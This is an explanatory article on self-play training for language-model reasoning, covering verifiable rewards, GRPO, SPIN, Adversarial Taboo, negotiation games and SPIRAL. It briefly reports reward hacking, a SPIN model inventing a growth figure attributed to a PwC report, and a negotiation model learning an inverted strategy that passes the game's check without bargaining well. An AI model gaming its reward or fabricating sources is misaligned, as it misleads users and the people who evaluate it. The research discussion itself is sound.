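# Self-play loops for language-model reasoning and how they fail

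## How a self-play loop for a language model works

Self-play is a machine-learning method in which a system generates its own practice. For example, a chess program can improve by playing against copies of itself, and a language model can write mathematics problems, attempt them and learn from the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), defines the term just as broadly, as training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. Game-playing programs have used self-play since the 1950s. Its use for teaching language models to reason dates mostly from 2024, and most published runs involve openly available models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Findings from these runs apply to models of about that size unless a study tested larger ones.

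### Rewards that a program can check

Most of these loops use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a mechanical check. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Lambert and colleagues (2024) and describes it as training on a dataset of problems x, each paired with a known answer y*. The model writes its own reasoning and ends with an answer y, and training maximises the average of a reward r(y, y*) that compares y with y*. RLVR needs only the final answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning, an older method, needs somebody to supply worked solutions for the model to imitate.

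The check can be simple. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the reward is +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. Its developers chose this rule over a learned reward model (a second network that scores answers) to avoid reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

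The training algorithm needs a rule for turning scores into updates to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used one called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

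If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training objectives, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

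If all eight attempts score alike, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The share of attempts that the check accepts is the problem's pass rate, and for right-or-wrong rewards it fixes the advantages completely:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Pass rate | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
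| 0 | 0 | none occur | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none occur |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a bias of the method that dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. One lucky guess at a problem far beyond the model can therefore have considerable weight in training.

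The lack of a training signal at pass rates of 0 and 1 matters more for self-play, because it makes a fixed set of problems less useful as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems with a pass rate of 1 kept rising during training, so the useful part of each batch kept shrinking. Its method discards problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1 and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 42 to 50 percent when this filter was added. The filter was the last of several changes added in sequence, so the eight-point gain may depend partly on the order.

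Producing new problems takes work. The 17,000 problems in the *DAPO* dataset came from web scraping, competition pages and manual annotation, and the developers had a model rewrite questions so that every answer became an integer that a program could read reliably. Zhao and colleagues argue that the effort of building such datasets may soon become unsustainable, and that a system that had surpassed humans might learn little from human-written problems. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, similarly motivate their work by saying that the supply of high-quality human data is running out. These are forecasts, and the point about superhuman systems is openly hypothetical, but the declining usefulness of a fixed problem set has been measured.

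### One turn of the loop

Self-play replaces the fixed dataset with a model that writes problems. The proposer (called the challenger or conjecturer in some papers) writes the problems, the solver attempts them, and the verifier decides whether the answers are right. In many systems, one model serves as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role.

Each turn starts with the proposer writing a problem. In the loop that Zhao and colleagues built, the proposer's prompt contains a few earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. The proposer might write a short Python program and an input, and the problem is to predict what the program will return. Such a loop may start with no human-written problems, but humans still influence it. Yu and colleagues had each of several models generate 1,000 queries without examples, and the queries differed markedly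 between models, which they attribute to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

The next step is the gate, a filter that selects which problems enter training. In this case, the gate only has to run the program. The loop drops the problem if the program crashes and otherwise uses the output as the answer key, so the proposer doesn't have to supply the answer.

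The solver then sees the program and the input, but not the output, and makes several attempts. The verifier compares each attempt with the recorded output. Researchers call the result a grounded reward, since it comes from a check outside the model. Many subjects have no such check, and the proposer's own answer is a poor substitute. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that both roles usually start from the same pretrained model, so there is no particular reason to trust the proposer over the solver. Some loops instead compute an intrinsic reward from the model's own outputs, for instance by treating the solver's most frequent answer as correct.

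Chen and colleagues rank ways of checking a model's answers, with proof checkers at the top, followed by running code, learned judges, and the model's agreement with itself. They find that the strength of reported self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern is consistent with a literature count by Yu and colleagues, which found self-play studies concentrated in fields with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics.

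The last step updates both roles. The loop converts the solver's scores into advantages and uses the pass rate of the same attempts to compute a learnability reward for the proposer. This reward favors problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because those are the ones the solver can learn from. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gets no reward if the pass rate is 0 or 1. The next turn begins with a slightly different proposer and solver, and if all goes well, the problems get harder at about the rate the solver improves.

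### Symmetric and asymmetric self-play

In symmetric self-play, the older kind, two players of one game share a single policy (the rule that turns a situation into an action), and there is no proposer. The program turns the board round for the second player. Examples include Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s and DeepMind's Go programs from 2016. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at both chess and Go. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains part of the appeal. A player wins almost every game against a much weaker opponent, and here too uniform results provide no learning signal, whereas a copy of the player is always a fair match.

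The proposer-solver loop descends from asymmetric self-play, in which the two sides have different jobs. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin et al., 2017) splits one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Bob's reward is −t_B and Alice's is the larger of 0 and t_B − t_A, leaving aside a scaling factor. For example, if Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice's reward is 7 and Bob's is −12. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is all the time that was left when Alice stopped. Alice therefore does best with the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete, because each extra step Alice takes reduces Alice's reward.

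In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first touched none of these objects, then set tasks involving one of them, and later two and three. This was a single training run, but it shows the intended effect, a curriculum that no person designed. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their learnability reward.

Alice proposed a task by doing it. If the environment can be reset, this proves that the task is possible and gives an exact test of whether Bob has completed it. A language model instead proposes tasks in words or code, and a problem in words may be ambiguous, unsolvable or impossible for anyone to check.

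### Why the guarantees for games do not carry over

Part of self-play's reputation rests on theorems that hold under specific assumptions. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume a fixed game with two players, a finite number of positions and moves, and one reward that the first player maximises and the second minimises. Go is such a game. The minimax theorem guarantees that these zero-sum games have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Training therefore has a definite target, and the distance to it is how much a perfect opponent could exploit the current strategies. Bai and Jin prove that, for their algorithm, this distance, summed over T steps, grows only about as fast as √T, so its average shrinks toward zero.

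Even in zero-sum games, training a player against its latest copy can go in circles. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this method assumes a roughly transitive game, where each player has something like a rating and the higher rating wins. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. A player that learns to beat rock plays paper, its successor plays scissors, and the next plays rock again, so every version beats the one before without any overall improvement. Bai and Jin's algorithm avoids this cycle by computing an equilibrium at every step instead of a reply to the last opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that outside zero-sum games, self-play can oscillate and leave policies that an opponent easily exploits. Most language tasks are not zero-sum because they are partly or wholly cooperative, as Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) observe in *Efficacy of Language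 Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*.

A loop that invents its own problems departs further from these assumptions. The game isn't fixed, because the proposer's output is the task itself and changes during training. The rewards also aren't strictly opposed. A zero-sum proposer would win by writing impossible problems, so designers instead reward it for problems the solver solves only some of the time, but the theorem requires a zero-sum game. Even without these differences, the proof would not be useful in practice, because its bound grows with the number of positions, and for a language model a position is any text it might have produced so far.

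The most serious gap, in my view of the argument's structure aside from any theorem, is one of purpose.

In Go, a player at equilibrium is one that nobody can beat, which is what the programmers wanted. Equilibrium between a proposer and a solver means only that neither can raise its own reward. This could happen when the solver has mastered one narrow type of problem but does no better on any outside test.

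Sukhbaatar and colleagues analysed this difficulty for Alice and Bob. They argue that, with finitely many states, deterministic moves and policies stored as complete tables, Bob takes the fastest route between any two states at equilibrium, because Alice could gain reward from any route on which he was slow. If training can make only small local changes, the argument covers only tasks that Alice has some chance of proposing. They concede that there is no guarantee with neural networks. In their experiment with a simulated swimming worm, for example, Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly practised swimming that way. They also found that self-play helped much less when its tasks conflicted with the skill they wanted to test.

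### Measuring what the solver gains

Because a loop isn't guaranteed to work, researchers have to test it. The obvious measure is average accuracy, but many studies also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on 25 percent of attempts has about a 90 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Pass@8 therefore shows roughly how many problems a model can solve at all, while accuracy reflects how reliably it solves them. One can rise without the other. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on human-written problems raised the accuracy of majority votes but not pass@k, and the paper tentatively concludes that training made correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability.

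The attempts also need to vary. When a method compares attempts within a group, eight identical answers receive identical scores, and every advantage is zero. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and entropy collapse is the state in which its outputs become nearly deterministic. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs, until the sampled answers to some problems were almost identical. It attributes part of this fall to a limit on how much each update can change a word's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a word at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, so the limit restricts unlikely words far more than likely ones. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent kept the entropy higher.

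A self-play loop can fail when the proposer writes tasks that are invalid, repetitive or already mastered by the solver. It can also fail when the verifier rewards wrong answers, because training then makes those answers more common. A third failure occurs when the solver's repeated attempts at a task become so alike that they no longer include both successes and failures, which the solver needs to compare in order to learn.

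## SPIN: training a model against its own earlier answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), one of the first self-play methods for language models. SPIN starts from a fixed dataset of prompts and answers, and each new version of the model learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from the previous version's. It uses neither a proposer nor a verifier. The aim is to improve the model further with a dataset already used for its supervised fine-tuning.

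### One round of training

In each round, the current model answers the prompts in the dataset. Training then raises the probability of the dataset's answer to each prompt relative to the model's own answer. The trained model writes the answers for the next round, and if training has worked, these are harder to tell from the dataset's.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then gives buses as historically the most popular choice. An early version of the model instead gave exact figures, such as 55 percent for cars, which the paper describes as possible hallucinations. One round later, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. But nothing in the training loop checks facts, including whether a cited report exists. After three rounds, the model answered a question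 about economic growth in Horsham with the usual disclaimer, then forecast growth of 2.3 percent a year and attributed the figure to a report by PwC.

In the experiments, the dataset's answers come from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's models, although the paper describes the answers as human. The model was therefore learning to imitate another language model, and the experiments don't measure how much SPIN gains from human writing.

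### The loss function and its relation to DPO

Each round minimises the following loss:

L = E[ ℓ( λ log(p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)) − λ log(p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)) ) ]

- x is a prompt, y is the dataset's answer to it, and y′ is the old model's answer.
- p_old(y|x) is the probability that the model at the start of the round would answer x with y, and p_new(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training.
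- λ is a positive number that controls how far the model moves in a round. A smaller λ allows a larger change.
- ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic loss, which shrinks toward zero as t grows.
- E is the average over prompts and their pairs of answers.

λ log(p_new/p_old) acts as a reward for an answer, and it is positive if training has made that answer more likely. At the start of a round, the rewards for y and y′ are both zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, then with λ = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

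Chen, Deng and colleagues derive this loss from a game between two players. The first tries to give the dataset's answers higher scores than the generated ones. The second writes answers and tries to get high scores, but is penalized for moving away from p_old. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second player's best strategy is exactly p_old multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the score is λ log(p_new/p_old), this strategy is p_new. One network can therefore play both parts, because training it to score answers also produces the next writer of answers.

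With the logistic loss, the formula is almost the same as that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. In DPO, y is the answer that a person or a stronger model preferred, and y′ is the one they rejected. DPO normally runs once against a fixed reference model, whereas SPIN replaces p_old every round. More importantly, SPIN has no judge and always treats the dataset's answer as the better one, so training lowers the probability of the model's own answer even if that answer is correct. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that for some prompts the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or even partly worse, and that training on such pairs can become unstable.

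### Why the loop stops at the dataset

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the old model already minimizes the training loss when its answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, p_data. If the distributions differ, training can lower the loss further for a suitable λ. The proof assumes that the loss function ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly.

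Suppose first that p_old equals p_data. Then y and y′ are two draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. Let z be the difference in reward inside ℓ. Swapping the answers turns z into −z, so the loss equals the average of ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]. Because ℓ is convex, this average can't be lower than ℓ(0), which an unchanged model already achieves.

Now suppose that p_old differs from p_data, and consider p_data itself as a candidate for the new model. At λ = 0 its loss is ℓ(0), the same as that of the old model. As λ increases from zero, the candidate's loss changes at the rate

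ℓ′(0) × [KL(p_data‖p_old) + KL(p_old‖p_data)]

Both divergences are positive and ℓ′(0) is negative, so for a small enough λ the candidate has a lower loss than the old model.

This shows where the loop can stop, but not that it will get there. A second theorem gives the exact result of one round with the logistic loss, provided that training finds the true minimum and the model can represent it. The new model is proportional to p_old × (p_data/p_old)^(1/λ). With λ = 1, it matches the dataset after one round. Ignoring the rescaling, λ = 5 closes a fifth of the gap in log-probability, while λ = 0.1 overshoots and leaves a gap nine times as large in the opposite direction. By this formula, repeated exact updates approach the dataset only if λ is greater than ½. The experiments at λ = 0.1 probably avoided this problem because they used a low learning rate and only two passes over the data, so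 training stopped long before the exact minimum.

Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN's fixed target distribution puts a ceiling on performance, and they suggest a changing target as future work. SPIN also needs the dataset's answers in every round, because they are the preferred answers in every pair. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that self-play keeps improving a model only if the pipeline ensures a gain in learnable information.

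### The gains in each round

The main experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. The researchers sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they combined the new answers with those from the previous round, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs.

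The table gives percentage scores on three of the six tests in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and the average over all six. GSM8K tests school-level arithmetic, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 | |
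| Round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 | +2.66 |
| Round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 | +1.32 |
| Round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 | +0.85 |
| Round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 | +0.19 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the total gain of five points, while MMLU fell by almost a point. The paper interprets the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value in the third round and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth. Both changes make the model's updates smaller, so the final gain of 0.19 is weak evidence that it had exhausted the data. The gain had already fallen from 2.66 to 1.32 points before either change.

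The comparison with ordinary training is more convincing. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered the average to 57.23. With extra passes within SPIN's first round, the score levelled off below that of the second round, so the fresh answers did help. A DPO version of the same starting model, trained on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, scored 61.31, and SPIN overtook it in the second round. Applying DPO with those pairs after SPIN's fourth round added another 0.89 points, so outside information could still improve the model when another round of SPIN barely did.

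### Instability in later runs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN for five rounds from the same starting model and tested it on ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.56 to 41.14 by the third round, then fell to 40.92 in the fourth and 40.62 in the fifth. Between the third and fifth rounds, MMLU fell from 57.74 to 53.59, while IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 14.46 to 22.88. The researchers were promoting a competing method, and the average fell by only half a point, but the four-point loss on MMLU is harder to dismiss.

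They offer two explanations. The first is that the training signal vanishes as the model improves. If y′ is identical to y, the two rewards cancel whatever the new model is, so the pair provides no training signal. They conclude that any model is then optimal, which is true if the two answers in every pair are identical, but not if they merely come from the same distribution. Two answers from the same distribution usually differ, and with the logistic loss the unchanged model is then the only optimum. In practice, training uses a finite set of pairs, and a model can keep lowering the loss by memorising which answers came from the dataset.

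The second explanation concerns the reward, which measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose the old model is 1,000 times as likely to produce y′ as y. If training doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, the loss falls, but y′ is still 250 times as likely as y. Wang and colleagues observed this mismatch in SPIN's second round, where y had a higher reward but a lower log-likelihood than y′ in nearly half of the samples. The loss can also fall while y becomes less likely, as long as the probability of y′ falls by a larger factor. Wang and colleagues only compared the two kinds of answer, so their measurements don't establish that this happened to the dataset's answers.

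T-SPIN, a version of SPIN, adds a third answer from the starting model and trains the model to prefer the previous round's answer to it. This comparison remains useful when the difference between the dataset answer and the previous round's answer fades. T-SPIN also removes p_old from the reward, so that a higher reward always means a higher probability. Its average score rose in every round and reached 43.47, although more than half of the gain over the starting model came from IFEval alone. A variant without the third answer reached only 41.79 but also did not decline in the late rounds, so removing p_old may account for some of the stability.

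SPIN's official code already contained an earlier fix that was missing from the formal algorithm. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that the code draws the rejected answers equally from the two previous versions of the model, whereas the algorithm uses only the latest. They tested the difference on gemma-2b, a smaller model from Google, and added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With two previous versions as opponents, the average over the six leaderboard tests rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60. With only the latest version, it barely improved, going from 46.63 to 46.57 and then 46.69.

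Mixing opponents is an old remedy for circular play, as in rock-paper-scissors. Alami and colleagues also tried fictitious play, in which all earlier versions of the model contribute equally to the opponent. Combined with their penalty, this slightly improved writing and answers about the humanities and science, but slightly weakened reasoning.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods, used in robotics, for learning from demonstrations. One player learns a reward that is high for the expert's behaviour and low for the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to increase that reward. Chen, Deng and colleagues noted that SPIN resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method by Ho and Ermon that uses separate networks for the two players. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also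 compares the two methods, since both train on demonstrations and the model's own samples.

Li and colleagues made the connection precise. They write the problem as

max over r, min over π: E_x[ σ( E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ) − ψ(r) ]

where π* is the expert that produced the dataset, π is the model, r is the reward, σ is an increasing function and ψ is a penalty that restricts the reward. If the two players take turns, and the model pays a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version, the reward can take the form λ log(p_new/p_old), and the result is SPIN. The choice of σ and ψ determines which distance between the model and the dataset the game minimises. For the logistic version of SPIN, it is a KL divergence. Iterative DPO and several other self-play methods that use a preference judge fit the same framework.

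Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also minimises a KL divergence from the dataset, so in theory both methods have the same destination. Li and colleagues compared them on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. The table shows the averages of their scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense, with three rounds for each self-play method:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
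|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIN ended within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models. The four tests don't include GSM8K or TruthfulQA, where SPIN originally made most of its gains, but the result suggests that SPIN's advantage over simpler training depends heavily on the starting model and the tests.

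The analysis also suggests that SPIN is unstable because it puts no limit on the reward, so training can always lower the loss a little further by making the old model's answers less likely. Li and colleagues prove that, after K rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to R²/√K, where R is the largest allowed reward. If R has no limit, neither does this bound, and it guarantees nothing about convergence. The proof doesn't cover SPIN as people normally use it, because it assumes a linear σ and a bounded reward, and it applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not to the last model.

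Their measurements fit the explanation. During SPIN training, the gradient norm, which measures the strength of the signal for changing the model, started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001. Their alternative, SPIF, penalises large rewards, so training pulls the reward of each dataset answer toward a fixed positive value and that of each generated answer toward the corresponding negative value. Once a reward reaches its target, training no longer pushes it further. SPIF's gradient norm mostly stayed between 10 and 100. *SPACE* (2025) is designed for the same stability but uses noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that trains a model to distinguish data from noise. Its scores fall between those of SPIN and SPIF.

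### After SPIN

SPIN's original results date from January 2024 and come mainly from one 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers still refine the method for general instruction following, but much of the work on reasoning now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR checks only the final answer, so a correct solution earns full reward even if it looks nothing like the one in the dataset. SPIN would train the model to favor the dataset's solution over it.

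SPIN also takes its prompts from the dataset in every round rather than generating new ones, so only the model's answers change. To train the model on other problems, someone must supply both new prompts and answers to them.

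## Word games, negotiation and board games as training for reasoning

Unlike SPIN, training on a game doesn't require a dataset of prompts and answers. Every move creates a new situation for the other player, and the rules determine the winner, so a model can keep playing copies of itself without running out of training data. Many games are also zero-sum, which brings training closer to the conditions where self-play has theoretical guarantees.

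Researchers train language models on games because playing well seems to require general skills, such as working through cases or estimating what an opponent knows, and they hope these skills carry over to mathematics and logic.

### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a two-player word game. The attacker receives a secret target word and tries to make the defender say it without noticing. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say the word itself. The defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to guess it, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. If neither player has won after five turns, the game is a tie.

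A short program can judge the result, so no person or second model has to assess the conversation. The program lists the forms of the target word, such as plurals and past tenses, and searches the players' messages for them.

The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and the training method divides each player's reward among their messages. Each message counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, because later messages are closer to the decisive mistake or guess. In a five-turn win, the last message gets about 30 percent of the reward and the first about 12 percent. In a one-turn win, the only message gets all of it. Cheng and colleagues note that this design encourages short games, and both players learned to win with less communication.

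The open models they used couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, so training began with imitation. GPT-4 played against itself on 30,000 common words, and the models learned to reproduce the winners' messages. Self-play then went through these steps in each round:

1. Copy the current model and have the copy play both sides, with one game for each word in a list of about 50,000.
2. Separate the attacker's wins from the defender's wins and discard the ties.
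3. Train the model as attacker on the first set and as defender on the second, with a penalty for moving too far from the copy.
4. Mix in examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, to preserve the model's other abilities.

This is offline training, since the model finishes all the games in a round before it learns from any of them. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds. They dropped the losers' messages and trained only on the winners', because negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the models' general use of language.

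The table shows the geometric mean of the scores on eight benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of reasoning:

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

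Imitating GPT-4 accounts for almost a third of LLaMA's total gain and about half of Baichuan's. The Alpaca row is the important control, because self-play training also included Alpaca data. One round of self-play beat this control by only 0.49 points for LLaMA and 0.29 for Baichuan. The lead grew over the next two rounds, but the control got no further training. More Alpaca data might not have helped much, since fine-tuning the original models on it for three rounds produced no steady improvement, and Baichuan got worse each time.

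Cheng and colleagues also argue that competition matters. They trained LLaMA on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, and both left it below its starting score. However, Guess My City covers a much narrower range of topics. The Twenty Questions model lost 2.7 points during the imitation stage, and self-play then recovered half of the loss. The comparison changes too many things at once to show that competition made the difference.

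### One negotiation with three different goals

Liao and colleagues tested competition more directly by changing the goal of a single game. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and a player's items can be worth at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the two lists add up to exactly the items available, the deal goes through, and otherwise both score zero.

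If the first player's items are worth X to them and the second player's are worth Y, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY

and the second player's is Y + λX. The game is cooperative with λ = 1, semi-competitive with λ = 0 and strictly competitive with λ = −1. A deal worth 6 points to one player and 8 to the other gives them rewards of 14 each in the cooperative game, 6 and 8 in the semi-competitive game, and −2 and +2 in the strictly competitive game.

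The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each round it played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards, for up to ten rounds. They also tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but these scored above zero too rarely to have anything to learn from. The average rewards were as follows:

| Goal | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With humans, before | With humans, after |
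|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Strictly competitive | 0 | 0 | no full trial | no full trial |

For comparison, the best possible average scores in self-play are 15 for the cooperative game and 7.5 for the semi-competitive one. GPT-4 scored 8.8 and 4.3 without training. The cooperative score with humans peaked before the tenth round and then started to fall.

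Most of these large gains came from learning to reach a valid deal at all. Before training, GPT-3.5 did so in only 6.8 percent of games against itself, because it invented items, contradicted itself or submitted lists that didn't match. After training, it did so in more than 90 percent. In semi-competitive games with humans, the agreement rate rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent. Dividing the average rewards by these rates gives about 6 points per completed deal before training and only slightly more afterwards. Liao and colleagues likewise found that scores no longer rose with training once they excluded failed negotiations with humans. They conclude that the model learned to follow instructions and stay consistent, with little sign that it bargained better.

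Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 once on a few hundred of GPT-4's cooperative games gave it a score of 11.0 in games with humans, close to the best result from repeated self-play.

The strictly competitive version failed. The average reward in self-play is always zero in this version, so it can't show whether the model is improving. Liao and colleagues instead had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4 and found no significant improvement. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal, even though the model reached deals with itself increasingly often.

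The model had learned to submit the list of items that its opponent should receive. Suppose the players agree that A will take three books and B will take two hats. If both players use this inverted strategy, A asks for the hats and B asks for the books. The lists still add up, so the game accepts the deal, even though each player gets the other's items. A human in B's place would ask for the hats, as agreed, but A would ask for them too, and the deal would fail.

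Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of successful games. Under strict competition, any unequal deal gives one player a negative reward, so that player would do better to make no deal. Few games therefore ended with a positive score, so the researchers had to add zero-scoring agreements to the training data. With so few examples, an odd habit that happened to produce valid deals could spread through later rounds.

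Deal or No Deal shows whether a model can play with new partners, but Liao and colleagues didn't test their models on mathematics or other reasoning tasks.

### SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did run such tests, after training models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck and deals each player one card. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that each values differently. The researchers chose the games to exercise spatial reasoning, probability and strategic planning.

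One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. The only reward comes at the end of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and it applies to everything the player wrote, including the reasoning. Training is online, so each of the 400 steps uses new games played by the current model. A run with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors.

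#### A separate baseline for each role

The first player often has an advantage, and this makes the results noisy as a training signal. SPIRAL's answer is role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), which keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R and A = R − b

where R is the result of the latest game and A is the advantage that training uses. Suppose that the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest. The running averages settle near +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. A win then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so training responds more strongly to the less expected result.

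A single average for both roles would be useless as a baseline because the two players' results always add up to zero, so the average would stay at zero. Most of the first player's messages would then get a positive advantage just because that player moved first. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, but a good one makes individual updates much less noisy.

Without RAE, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving only a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent, and its general reasoning score fell from 44 to 40. With RAE, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40 to 47. Liu and colleagues call the failure "thinking collapse" and place it at step 100, 150 or 200 in different parts of the paper.

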